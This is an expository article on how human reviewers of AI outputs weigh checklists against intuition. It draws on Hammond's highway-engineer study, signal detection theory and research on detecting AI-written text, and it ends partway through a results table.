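# How human reviewers of AI outputs divide judgement between checklists and intuition

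## Two ways of reviewing an AI output

Reviewing an AI output means judging whether a text, image, answer, translation or piece of code from an AI system is good enough to use. A reviewer can check the output item by item against stated criteria, or can read it and recognise that something is right or wrong. Most reviewers do some of both. Psychologists studied these two ways of judging in doctors, engineers and other professionals long before people reviewed AI outputs, and most of the terms used to describe them come from that work.

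The question matters in practice because law and company policy rely on human review. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) cautions that adding a human to an automated process does not by itself improve outcomes. The outcomes depend heavily on how that person checks the system's output.

### One answer, two reviewers

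Suppose an AI system drafts a one-page brief on three companies' latest quarterly results, with revenue, net income and operating margin for each and a sentence or two of explanation. The draft has two faults. It gives a supermarket chain's net income as $412 million, but the figure in the company's filing is $421 million. It also attributes a software firm's 60% jump in net income to strong demand, when the firm had in fact sold its headquarters at a profit.

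One reviewer works from a checklist of the nine figures and compares each with the filings. She finds the transposed digits but passes the sentence about strong demand, because her list covers only figures and the software firm's figures are all correct.

A colleague who has read such briefs for fifteen years spends a minute on the same page. He stops at the software firm because a 60% rise in profit on 2% revenue growth looks wrong to him, perhaps before he can say why. He passes over the $412 million because it is an ordinary figure for a supermarket chain. Experience could not reveal that error, since the correct figure is not on the page. He notices breaks in a familiar pattern but misses errors that fit it, whereas she finds whatever somebody thought to put on the list.

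*Counting the Bandages* (2026) had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, check AI-drafted briefs and varied how many lookups it could make. In batches of 25 defective drafts, the model caught none with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. When it had one lookup, it picked the defective line about twice as often as a random choice would have (32% against 15%), so something in the drafts apparently guided its choice, even though it caught nothing by reading alone. In a related trial, all 20 reviews that looked up a line exposing the wrong figure went on to fix it, so the misses there came from not looking. The paper notes that the experiment is not direct evidence about people.

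### The terms

The reviewer with the list used analysis, which means judging by steps that the reviewer can state and another person can retrace. *Clinical Reasoning in Forensic Psychiatry* (Raharjanti, Wiguna and colleagues, 2021) applies much the same test to doctors, whose reasoning counts as analytical if every step can be justified and retraced. The reviewer's colleague used intuition, which means judging by quickly recognising a pattern, without steps the reviewer can fully state.

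A checklist is a fixed list of items that the reviewer confirms or rejects separately. A rubric is a list of criteria with rules for turning them into marks, such as "start at five for accuracy and take off one for each wrong figure". An overall score is a single rating or preference for the whole output, such as "seven out of ten" or "answer A is better than answer B". Checklists and rubrics push a reviewer towards analysis and an overall score leaves more room for intuition, but a reviewer can still tick "the tone is appropriate" at a glance or work out an overall score carefully.

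A cue is any observable feature of an output that a reviewer can use as evidence of its quality or origin. A polished style is a cue even if polished answers are not more often correct. Cue validity is how strongly a cue is actually related to what the reviewer is trying to judge. The idea goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who measured validity as a correlation, from −1 to 1. *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes an early study of how clinicians use cues. In 1954 a student of the American psychologist Kenneth Hammond asked ten clinicians to judge the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between the clinicians' judgements and the patients' IQ scores was 0.47. Some clinicians relied on cues with no validity, and others neglected valid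 cues.

Sometimes the cue comes from another machine, such as a "verified" mark beside a figure. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it, or to overlook what the machine leaves out. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein describe it as operators becoming more passive and less vigilant when algorithms are in charge.

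### Two systems of thought, or one continuum

Dual-process theories attribute intuition and analysis to two kinds of mental process. In the popular version, System 1 is automatic and nearly effortless, while System 2 is slow and deliberate, as when someone multiplies 17 by 24. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, defend the distinction but use the terms Type 1 and Type 2 processing, because the older labels wrongly suggest that each type is a single system in the brain. They argue that Type 2 processing makes hypothetical thinking possible and draws heavily on working memory, the limited store in which people hold and manipulate information. Type 1 processing is autonomous and doesn't require working memory. Speed and bias are typical of Type 1 processing but don't define it. Evans and Stanovich call it a fallacy that errors always come from intuition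 and right answers always come from deliberate thought, so a reviewer who works slowly and deliberately can still misjudge an output.

Theorists disagree about how the two types of thinking interact. Evans and Stanovich hold that a fast answer comes first and that deliberate thought may or may not correct it, while others hold that the two run in parallel. Medicine has a similar dispute. Raharjanti and colleagues contrast Croskerry, who holds that doctors turn to analysis when they recognise no pattern, with Pelaccia, who holds that analysis always tests the first guess. If Croskerry is right, a reviewer may never deliberately check an output that looks familiar and correct.

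Some critics doubt that there are two types of thinking. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on Evans and Stanovich, finds their model hard to distinguish from a single-process account. Later experiments also made the distinction less clear. According to *Single-Heuristic Reasoning*, time pressure or a distracting second task made analytical answers only slightly rarer, so people evidently reach many such answers immediately.

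Hammond's cognitive continuum theory instead treats intuition and analysis as the two ends of a scale, with most judgement falling somewhere between them. He called these mixtures quasirational, which he did not mean as a criticism. A person's position on the scale depends on the task and on what they know about it, a claim Hammond tested on highway engineers. People also move along the scale as they work. Dhami and Mumpower report that people tend to stay where they are when they succeed and shift when they fail. *A spiral model of musical decision-making* quotes Hammond's concession that the continuum is an abstraction and that "no one has ever seen" it.

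Evans and Stanovich also accept a continuum, but only of thinking styles within Type 2. They would ask whether deliberate thought intervened during a review, whereas Hammond would ask how much intuition and analysis the reviewer used and whether that mixture suited the task. Hammond's approach is easier to apply to review work, because a reviewer may read a page quickly, stop at one sentence and then check it step by step.

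Intuition and analysis also tend to produce different kinds of error. Brunswik found that intuitive judgements were seldom exactly right and seldom far off, whereas analysis gave many exactly right answers and an occasional large error. For example, a reviewer checking the brief who reads from the six-month column of a filing instead of the three-month column will get one figure after another wrong despite following every step.

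### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgements fail. Klein had studied fireground commanders who made good decisions under time pressure without comparing options. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both accepted Herbert Simon's account of skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation gives the expert access to something stored in memory. It follows that skilled intuition requires an environment with valid cues and an adequate opportunity to learn them through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

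Their best illustration comes from nurses in neonatal intensive care, who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how. Researchers took them through specific incidents and identified the cues, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. The cues then went into a training programme for new nurses, so part of what began as intuition could be written down and taught. Stock traders are the contrasting case. If public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it, so traders can develop little reliable intuition even over a long career.

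Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which infected them and made his hunches come true.

The practised reader of financial briefs probably meets the first condition, since profit and revenue usually bear some relation to each other. He meets the second only if someone tells him afterwards which briefs were wrong. A reviewer who marks hundreds of outputs a week but never hears about the faults he missed gets practice without feedback. AI may also reduce the practice. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee an AI system by doing the work that the system now does for them.

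Kahneman and Klein agreed that confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy, so reviewers' reports of how sure they are don't reliably show whether they are right. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt that he knew how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no validity, but he remained confident in them even after learning this. People often feel confident because the available information is consistent, so weak but repetitive evidence can make them very confident. Fluent, internally consistent AI text may therefore make reviewers overconfident, though this is an inference from Kahneman and Klein's argument and they did not test it.

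A professional can be skilled at one kind of judgement and poor at a closely related one, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Neither the professional nor an onlooker can easily tell where the skill ends. For example, a reviewer who spots clumsy translations at once may be much worse at spotting wrong dosages.

Fixed rules have the better record where cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgements with mechanical ones. The mechanical method did better in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no difference in 65. They attribute much of this advantage to consistency, because a formula always gives the same answer to the same case and people often do not. This is some support for rubrics, but a formula needs a sound list of variables and a measurable outcome, and reviewers of AI outputs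 often have neither.

### Misses and false alarms

A reviewer can make two kinds of error. A miss is passing a faulty output, and a false alarm is rejecting a sound one. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, and that a reviewer catches 90% of the faulty ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. She catches 45 faulty outputs and misses 5. She also rejects 95 of the 950 sound outputs, so about two thirds of the 140 outputs she rejects are sound. That share is high, even though both rates look respectable, because sound outputs outnumber faulty ones by nineteen to one.

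Signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception, separates two things behind these numbers. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it for people who check AI outputs. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell faulty outputs from sound ones. The criterion is how much evidence of a fault she needs before she rejects. With *H* for the share of faulty outputs she catches and *F* for the share of sound outputs she rejects, the usual formulas are:

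*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *d′* is sensitivity, *c* is the criterion, and *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. For the reviewer above, *z*(0.9) is 1.28 and *z*(0.1) is −1.28, so *d′* is 2.56 and *c* is zero. If her sensitivity stays the same and only her standard moves, the formulas give these results, rounded to whole outputs:

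| Standard | Faults caught | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter (rejects 20% of sound outputs) | 48 | 2 | 190 |
| Original (rejects 10%) | 45 | 5 | 95 |
| Laxer (rejects 2%) | 35 | 15 | 19 |

A reviewer who moves from the original standard to the stricter one catches 3 more faults but raises 95 more false alarms. The change is worthwhile only if a miss does more than about thirty times as much harm as a false alarm, which may be true for a drug dosage but is unlikely for a product description. To reduce both kinds of error, the reviewer needs higher sensitivity, which could come from better cues or access to the filings.

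Comparing two ways of reviewing therefore requires the rate of false alarms as well as the share of faults caught. A reviewer who catches more faults with a checklist may have become better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones, or may only have become quicker to reject. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, make the same point about people whose detection rate falls during a long watch. Their false alarms rise if they have lost sensitivity, but fall if they have only come to demand more evidence.

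An AI's advice can change how much evidence people require before saying yes (their criterion) without visibly changing their accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion was 0.19 to 0.34 lower in all the groups with recommendations than among people working alone. The group with tools and no recommendation showed no significant shift, though it took longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision against 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling when a theme was present and when it was absent,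 but their knowledge made no difference to the criterion. The participants were lay people solving word puzzles over 20 trials, so the result at most suggests that professional reviewers may be affected in the same way.

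## The highway engineers experiment

In the early 1980s Hammond tested his continuum theory on 21 highway engineers. Hammond, Hamm and colleagues reported the study in *The Relative Efficacy of Intuitive and Analytical Cognition* (1984) and published it as a journal article in 1987. Each engineer judged the same forty roads for beauty, safety and traffic capacity, first from film strips, then from bar graphs, and then with formulas the engineers wrote themselves. Because everyone worked under all nine conditions, the researchers could compare each engineer's intuition with that engineer's own analysis.

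Most earlier research had compared quick human judgements with the output of a formula from statistics or logic. Hammond and colleagues objected that experts often disagree about which formula is the right standard. If the formula also defines the right answer, intuition can match it but never beat it. Researchers also apply their formulas to correct information and without arithmetic errors, whereas people who analyse a problem may use wrong figures or miscalculate.

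Hammond (1986), in *A Theoretically Based Review of Theory and Research*, added that people hold analysis and intuition to different standards. They expect an analysis to follow a sound method, but an intuition only to turn out true. In the engineers experiment, the researchers scored both by how closely the answers agreed with an outside measure of each road.

### Three questions and three displays

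The questions differed in how far engineers could calculate the answers. Engineers routinely use a published manual to calculate a road's capacity, the number of vehicles it can carry in an hour. They have no standard equation for safety, but they broadly agree on which features matter, such as lane width and the number of curves per mile. They have neither a rule nor an agreed list of features for aesthetics. One engineer predicted that if anybody asked how he had reached his aesthetic judgements, he would have to say he didn't know.

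Each film strip showed about a hundred views of a one- to three-mile stretch of two-lane rural highway in Colorado. The engineer rated what he saw from 1 to 10. The bar graphs showed him a number for each of eight to ten features of the road. For the formulas, he received only the names of the same features, with paper, pencil and a calculator, and had to write a rule that would work for any two-lane rural road. The engineers took an average of 64 seconds to make a judgement from film and 19 seconds from a bar graph. Most of them averaged 51 minutes on the formulas, and three who received detailed guidance averaged 2 hours and 40 minutes.

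These conditions roughly match ways of reviewing AI outputs. Watching the film strip is like reading an output from beginning to end, reading the bar graph is like reading a panel of automatic scores, and writing the formula is like writing a rubric.

The researchers determined the right answers differently for safety, capacity and aesthetics. For safety they used each road's accident rate over seven years, leaving out one road with an extreme rate. For capacity they averaged the results of two procedures in the engineers' own manual. For aesthetics they combined the ratings of 91 citizens who had looked at the film strips, slides or photocopied frames. Only the safety answers came from events on the roads, while the capacity answers came from analysis and the aesthetics answers from other people's intuition.

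### Which tasks invite intuition

Hammond and colleagues listed ten properties of a task that should lead people towards intuition or towards analysis when they get no feedback:

| Property | Invites intuition | Invites analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cues | More than five | Few |
| Presentation of cues | All at once | One after another |
| Measurement of cues | By eye, unreliable | By instrument, reliable |
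| Values of cues | Continuous, varied, normally distributed | Either-or or specific numbers, distribution unknown |
| Overlap among cues | High | Low |
| Ready-made division into parts | Little | Much |
| Uncertainty about the right answer | High | Low |
| Best rule for combining cues | Close to a weighted sum | Strongly nonlinear |
| Weights in that rule | Nearly equal | Unequal |
| Rule available to the judge | No | Yes |

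The list is based on what a person can do in each situation. Someone who has to judge many overlapping cues at once by eye, and knows no rule for combining them, will form a rough average. That average stays fairly accurate even if the person weighs some cues wrongly or misjudges the exact form of a relationship. Someone with a few precise measurements and a known rule can work through the steps instead.

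The researchers chose the word "induce" because the properties influence people without forcing them. An engineer can still analyse a beautiful view when there is plenty of time, or guess at a calculation when in a hurry.

The researchers also separated the display from the underlying problem. A logic puzzle is the same problem in symbols, ordinary language or a picture, but people may be more tempted to guess when they see the picture. The researchers paired each of three problems with each of three displays, so they could estimate how much the problem and the display each affected the way the engineers thought.

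### The two indices

The task index combined eight measures:

- the number of cues;
- the overlap among them, as their average correlation;
- the reliability of their measurement;
- how far the researchers had already divided the problem into parts;
- whether the engineer had a rule for combining the cues;
- how nonlinear the best rule was;
- how unequal its weights were;
- how well the cues predicted the right answer.

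The researchers scored each measure so that a higher number meant a stronger pull towards analysis, and added the eight together. They used a plain sum because nobody knew which properties mattered most. The totals were:

| Problem | Film strips | Bar graphs | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics | 1.84 | 3.53 | 4.09 |
| Safety | 5.38 | 6.90 | 7.47 |
| Capacity | 6.96 | 8.56 | 9.13 |

The scores rise in the intended order but not in equal steps. The scores for bar graphs and formulas are close together, while those for film strips are far from both. Even judging safety from film scores higher than writing a formula for aesthetics, so using a formula moved the aesthetics problem only part of the way towards analysis.

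The cognition index described how the engineer actually thought, using four measures taken from his answers. The first was consistency, or how well a fixed rule could reproduce his judgements. The second was how far his judgements departed from a simple weighted sum. The third was the distribution of his errors, since the researchers expected analysis to produce many nearly exact answers and a few very bad ones. The fourth was his confidence in his method minus his confidence in his answers, because people tend to trust the procedure when they calculate and the result when they use intuition.

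The researchers rescaled each of the four measures separately for each engineer, then added them. A high score therefore means that an engineer thought more analytically in that condition than in his other conditions, not that he was more analytical than a colleague.

### The lens model equation

To find out why a judgement was accurate or inaccurate, the researchers used the lens model equation. The name comes from Brunswik's picture of cues as a lens between the judge and the thing judged. In its standard form the equation is:

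*r*ₐ = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

- *r*ₐ is achievement, the correlation between the engineer's judgements and the right answers across the forty roads.
- *R*ₑ is the predictability of the environment, or how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the right answers.
- *R*ₛ is the engineer's consistency, or how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts his own judgements. Hammond called it cognitive control.
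- *G* is knowledge, the correlation between the predictions of those two weighted sums. It is high when the engineer weighs the cues much as he should.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It is above zero if the engineer makes good use of something that they omit, such as a combination of two cues. The two square roots show how much each sum leaves unexplained.

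When *C* is close to zero, achievement is *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ. If an engineer's knowledge (*G*) is 0.90, the predictability of the environment (*R*ₑ) is 0.90 and his consistency (*R*ₛ) is 0.70, his achievement is about 0.57. Perfect knowledge would raise it only to 0.63, whereas perfect consistency would raise it to 0.81. Someone who knows roughly what matters but applies that knowledge unevenly may therefore gain more from a fixed rule than from further training. The equation explains the advantage that Kahneman and Klein attributed to mechanical methods.

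A formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, so its *R*ₛ would be 1 even if it contained a mistake. For the formula condition, the researchers therefore measured control by reconstructing the formula the engineer had meant to write and correlating its answers with those of the formula he handed in.

### How far the task shaped the thinking

The task had a clear effect on how the engineers thought. Across the nine conditions, the correlation between the task index and the cognition index averaged 0.506. It was positive for 19 of the 21 engineers, but statistically significant for only nine of them.

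The display and the underlying problem had almost the same total effect in a regression that included both, although their coefficients were 0.599 and 0.244. Each coefficient gives the effect of a one-point change on the task index. Changing the display from film strips to formulas moved that index by about 2.2 points, while changing the problem from aesthetics to capacity moved it by about 5.1. Multiplying each change by its coefficient gives a total effect of 1.3 for the display and 1.2 for the problem. Their separate correlations with the cognition index were also nearly equal, at 0.384 and 0.391.

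The effect of the display is also hard to separate from the effect of practice. All the engineers judged the roads first from film strips and then from bar graphs, and then wrote formulas, with at least a week between sessions. The researchers fixed this order because earlier work had found that analysis influences later intuitive judgements but not the reverse. But by the time they wrote their formulas, the engineers had already judged the same roads on the same three questions twice.

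*Moment by Moment Variation in the Cognitive Activity of Experts* (Hamm, 1985) describes experiments in which William Howell's group varied 14 task properties one at a time. Hammond's predictions usually held, but not always. Time pressure, for example, made people more intuitive when they had to combine information or decide when to stop collecting it, but not when they had to allocate emergency resources, a more complicated task with several parts.

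People also have beliefs about which kinds of decision call for reason. Inbar, Cone and Gilovich (2010), in *People's Intuitions About Intuitive Insight and Intuitive Choice*, asked 22 students how far each of 25 choices, from picking a dessert to siting a toxic waste dump, should rest on intuition or reason. Other groups rated the same choices on other qualities. The students favoured reason more for choices whose outcomes were rated as easier to evaluate objectively (a correlation of 0.89) and for choices that seemed to proceed step by step (0.82). The importance of the choice was much more weakly related to their preference for reason, and that correlation was not statistically significant.

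Inbar and colleagues then created a real conflict between reason and intuition. They had 41 students choose a jar for a draw that could win them a cookie. One jar held 1 winning piece out of 10, and the other held 9 out of 100, which looks attractive but gives a lower chance. When the draw alone decided the prize, 38% chose the jar with the better odds. When the experimenter presented the same draw as the first of three steps, with a flow chart on the desk, 70% did. Inbar and colleagues advised caution because the sample was small and the experimenter had guessed the hypothesis. Another experiment found a similar effect when they described a gamble in exact rather than vague terms.

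The flow chart apparently made a reasoned answer seem more appropriate, even though it didn't change the odds in either jar or give the students a better way to calculate them. A numbered review form could have a similar effect on a reviewer of AI outputs, whether or not its items cover the faults that matter.

People's beliefs about when to reason don't always agree with Hammond's list. In another study by Inbar and colleagues, people thought they should rely more on reason when buying complex products such as computers than simple ones such as toothpaste. But complex products have many features to consider, and Hammond counted a large number of cues among the things that lead people to intuition. A reviewer might believe that a long, complicated answer needs careful analysis and still judge it by general impression.

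### Which display gave the most accurate judgements

Hammond and colleagues wanted to know whether analysis sets an upper limit that intuition can't exceed. They counted the engineers who judged more accurately from film strips or bar graphs than with their own formula. They then repeated the comparison using knowledge, *G*, which removes the effect of inconsistency and of slips in the formulas:

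| Problem | Another display beat the formula | The same, comparing knowledge only |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 11 of 20 engineers | 12 of 20 |
| Safety | 11 of 21 | 12 of 21 |
| Aesthetics | 3 of 21 | 14 of 21 |

Intuition can be more accurate than analysis. About half the engineers judged capacity better without a formula than with one, even though the right answer came from a calculation their profession uses every day.

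However, the table doesn't show that intuition is as good as analysis. The formula counted as losing if an engineer did better with either of the other two displays. If the three displays were equally good and only luck separated them, the formula would lose for about two-thirds of the engineers, or 14 of the 21. It lost less often than that on every problem. Hammond and colleagues also report some evidence on all three problems that engineers did best with formulas, next best with bar graphs and worst with film strips. When they compared knowledge alone, the formulas lost about as often as luck would produce, so much of the formulas' advantage seems to have come from consistency.

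On aesthetics, 18 of the 21 engineers came closest to the citizens' ratings when they used a formula, although Hammond had expected film strips to work best. Most had no idea how to write a formula for aesthetics, and 15 just used a weighted sum of the factors, compared with four on each of the other problems.

That method worked very well because the citizens' ratings also behaved like a weighted sum. The eight aesthetic cues overlapped heavily, with an average correlation of 0.56, so almost any reasonable weights would have given similar answers. The engineers evidently combined the cues in much the same way when they judged by eye, but less consistently.

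The aesthetics formulas also relied on human intuition. No instrument can measure how attractive a road's scenery is, so the researchers took the cue values from 14 of the citizens, who had watched the film strips and rated each road on each cue. The engineers' formulas only combined these ratings. They show that arithmetic can combine intuitive judgements well, but not that analysis can replace the person who looks at the road. Many rubrics for AI outputs work the same way. A reviewer decides by impression that an answer's tone deserves four out of five, and a fixed rule adds that mark to the others.

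### Two slips

The formulas produced the worst performances in the experiment as well as the best. One engineer, writing a formula for safety, began by giving each of his ten cues a weight of 0.10. He raised the important ones to 0.12 and meant to lower some others to 0.08, but wrote 0.8 instead. As a result, the cues he considered least important counted more than six times as much as the most important ones. His answers correlated only 0.071 with the accident rates, and his average error was 44.2 on a scale he intended to run from 0 to 32.

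Another engineer built his capacity formula by starting from a maximum of 2,500 vehicles an hour and subtracting an amount for each unfavourable feature. He put in an extra minus sign, so he tended to assign higher capacities to roads that could carry less traffic, and his answers had a correlation of −0.574 with the right ones. When the researchers corrected the sign and one minor mistake, the correlation rose to 0.879, which moved him from last place among the engineers to first.

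Both men knew about roads and had sensible plans. Either might have caught his mistake by trying his formula on a few familiar roads, since one formula produced impossible accident rates and the other gave the wrong roads higher scores.

Mistakes were more common in the formulas than in judgements from film or bar graphs, but they didn't always affect the results much. Eight engineers made mistakes in their aesthetics formulas, yet the median correlation between the faulty and corrected versions was 0.997. It was 0.715 for the seven faulty safety formulas and 0.668 for the nine faulty capacity formulas. The aesthetic cues overlapped heavily, so a wrong weight on one hardly mattered when the others carried the same information. For safety and capacity, a wrong weight or sign could change the whole result.

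### Why the two modes fail differently

The engineers' slips fit Brunswik's finding that analysis is usually exact but occasionally far off. A mistake in one step of an analysis carries through the remaining steps and can produce an error of any size. A person who judges by intuition misreads many cues slightly and combines them a little differently each time, but these small errors partly cancel out.

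Sundh, Collsiöö and colleagues (2020), in *Precise/not precise (PNP)*, turned this idea into a statistical model. They assume that a person is trying to apply some rule *g* to the information *x*, and that each answer *y* comes about in one of two ways:

*y* = *g*(*x*), with probability 1 − *λ*

*y* = *g*(*x*) + random error, with probability *λ*

*λ* should be low for someone who calculates, because most of their answers will be exact, and close to 1 for someone who relies on intuition, because nearly all of their answers will be slightly off. The researchers can estimate *λ* from a person's answers without asking how the person reached them.

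In their first experiment, 46 people estimated areas. Some received the base and height of a triangle as numbers, some saw the triangle, and some saw an irregular blob of the same area. The median *λ* was 0.05 for the numbers, 0.86 for the visible triangles and 0.92 for the blobs. When people made errors, those with a low *λ* tended to make larger ones. As Brunswik had claimed, calculation produced errors less often than perception did, but the errors were larger.

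The second experiment supported only part of the claim. Ninety people solved numerical problems, each with an answer they could reach by multiplying or dividing. They mostly gave exact answers for abstract arithmetic, areas, speeds and the expected value of lotteries. When they predicted a student's grade from motivation and ability, or said what they would pay for a lottery ticket, most of their answers were inexact. This time, Sundh and colleagues found no support for the idea that people who calculated made larger errors. They suggest that intuitive errors may be especially small in visual perception, which evolution has tuned well, and that the contrast with calculation may not extend to intuitive judgements about numbers.

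Most reviewing involves words, code and numbers. For this kind of work, the evidence that analysis fails less often than intuition is stronger than the evidence that its failures are larger. The engineers' slips show that a large failure can happen, but not how often reviewers should expect one.

One participant's answers in the second experiment show how averages can conceal the difference between the modes. This person offered exactly the expected value for 25 of 32 lotteries and was far off on the other 7. A conventional regression on the same answers made it look as if the person overvalued every lottery by about 60%, with moderate errors throughout. An adviser relying on that regression would try to correct a general bias, when the person only needed to find the seven failed calculations.

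Sundh and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people learned from 300 rounds of feedback to predict a quantity from four cues. Nobody ended up calculating, and the lowest *λ* was 0.854, even among people who had evidently learned a general rule. These people knew roughly how each cue mattered but combined the cues informally, a mixture Hammond called quasirational.

### Whether matching helps

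Hammond predicted that engineers would do best when the display suited the problem, with film strips for aesthetics, bar graphs for safety and formulas for capacity. To test this, the researchers scored each of the nine conditions 2 if display and problem matched, 1 if they were one step apart and 0 if two steps apart. The correlation between this score and accuracy averaged −0.179.

With that coding, a negative correlation means that the engineers were slightly less accurate when display and problem matched. Yet Hammond and colleagues say the figure shows slightly higher accuracy with a match, and they repeat this in their summary. The results for the separate problems fit the negative sign better. Formulas did best on capacity, as predicted, but they also did best on aesthetics, where they were predicted to do worst. The predicted order did not appear on safety. Hammond and colleagues write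 that these results "clearly disconfirm" the prediction.

They had more success with a different prediction, that engineers would be more accurate when their thinking matched the task, regardless of the display. For each condition, they calculated the distance between the task index and the cognition index. The correlation between this distance and accuracy averaged −0.370, so accuracy tended to fall as the distance grew.

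This result also looks weaker when the problems are analyzed separately. On capacity, most engineers were more accurate in the conditions where they thought more analytically. On safety, the predicted order appeared no more often than expected by chance, and on aesthetics, the results again went in the opposite direction.

Part of the relationship may also come from how the researchers measured thinking. Consistency counts towards the cognition index, and by the lens model equation it also raises accuracy. On an analytical problem such as capacity, a more consistent engineer is therefore more accurate, and his measured thinking matches the task more closely. Consistency also makes him more accurate on aesthetics, even though it moves his measured thinking further from the task. The results roughly follow this pattern, which could arise even if matching had no effect on accuracy.

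Later papers usually cite the 1987 article for a simpler conclusion. Inbar and colleagues write that performance was highest when thinking matched the task, and Ayal, Rusou and colleagues (2015) say much the same in *Determinants of judgment and decision making quality*. Neither mentions the exception for aesthetics.

Ayal and colleagues did find a benefit from matching in an experiment of their own. They showed 40 students 28 pairs and asked them to choose either the multiplication with the larger result or the nicer face. They told half the students that logic leads to the best decisions and the other half that intuition does. Students in the logic group also had to write down reasons before each choice.

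The researchers then counted contradictions, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. On the multiplications, the logic group averaged 4.7 contradictions and the intuition group 8.2. On the faces, the logic group averaged 2.5 and the intuition group 0.4.

This is better evidence for matching than the engineers' aesthetic judgements, but each group had only ten students, and writing reasons 28 times may have tired or distracted the logic group. Contradictions measure consistency rather than truth, and the choices about faces have no right answer. The multiplications do have right answers, and the logic group was right 68% of the time, compared with 56% for the intuition group.

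### Changing mode during the work

The cognition index gave each engineer one score per condition, so it could not show any shifts between intuition and analysis while he worked. Hamm studied these shifts in six engineers who had thought aloud while writing their three formulas. He divided the recordings into short segments, rated how intuitive or analytical each one was, and noted which part of the job the engineer was doing.

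Hamm found that the engineers moved between analysis and intuition even though they were all doing the same formal task. On average, they were more analytical when writing about capacity than about aesthetics. They also switched modes faster on capacity than on aesthetics, where they expected less of their formulas. Hammond had predicted this difference in switching because he thought people alternate between modes when a task requires a high standard but settle for a steady compromise when a rough answer will do.

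Hammond thought that people switch between intuition and analysis after a failure. Hamm considered the possibility that they switch after a success, starting each part of a job intuitively, growing more analytical until they finish it, and then returning to intuition for the next part. He found that the engineers used different modes for different parts of the work, which suggests that some of the switching came from the changing demands of the job.

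A rubric writer probably works similarly, sensing that an answer is unclear, defining clarity, and then checking whether the definition fits that answer. Hamm found that engineers who spent more of their time on certain activities and parts of the job wrote more accurate formulas. With only six engineers and eighteen formulas, he could not tell whether those habits made the formulas more accurate or better engineers simply worked that way.

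## Telling AI-written text from human writing

Whether a person or an AI model wrote a text has a definite answer, so researchers can mark readers' judgements right or wrong. The question is narrower than most review work because knowing who wrote an article doesn't establish whether it is accurate. Readers see many overlapping cues at once and have no agreed rule for combining them, and on Hammond's list these conditions should lead them towards intuition.

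### Early results close to chance

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) reports that untrained readers could not tell human writing from the output of GPT-3, an early large language model. The readers judged mostly by surface qualities and underestimated what the model could do. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022), Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman tested whether 4,600 people could identify AI-written self-descriptions for job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb listings. In the three main experiments, readers were right 50 to 52% of the time. Neither payment for correct answers nor immediate feedback made much difference.

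Knowing the subject has not helped much either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, covers a study in which 63 German university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones. In another study in the review, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell AI-written advice from expert advice.

### Five experts and 300 articles

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, got a very different result. They took 150 short articles from eight American publications and had AI models write another 150 from the same titles and subtitles. Nine annotators, hired on a freelancing platform, labelled articles as human-written or AI-written. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the passages they used as clues and explained each decision in a paragraph.

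All nine annotators read the first batch of 60 articles, half of them written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Four annotators had never used AI models or did not use them for writing. They caught 56.7% of the AI articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones. The other five, whom Russell and colleagues call experts, often used AI for writing and editing. They caught 92.7% of the AI articles and flagged 3.3% of the human ones. Sensitivity (*d′* in signal detection theory) was about 0.1 for the first group and 3.3 for the experts. Average confidence was similar, at 4.03 and 4.39.

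This comparison overstates the value of experience, because the researchers also selected the experts for accuracy. One had already done very well in a pilot study. To find more, the researchers gave five difficult articles to ten people with a background in writing or editing who often used AI and had edited its output. Five of them got at least four right, and four of those five then labeled at least 54 of the first 60 articles correctly. Candidates needed a high score on that first batch to count as experts, and six of the ten did not qualify despite their experience.

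The other four batches are a fairer test, since the experts had not seen those articles before. The table shows how many of the 30 AI articles in each batch each expert caught, followed by how many of the 30 human articles they wrongly flagged:

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-Pro | o1-Pro, humanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
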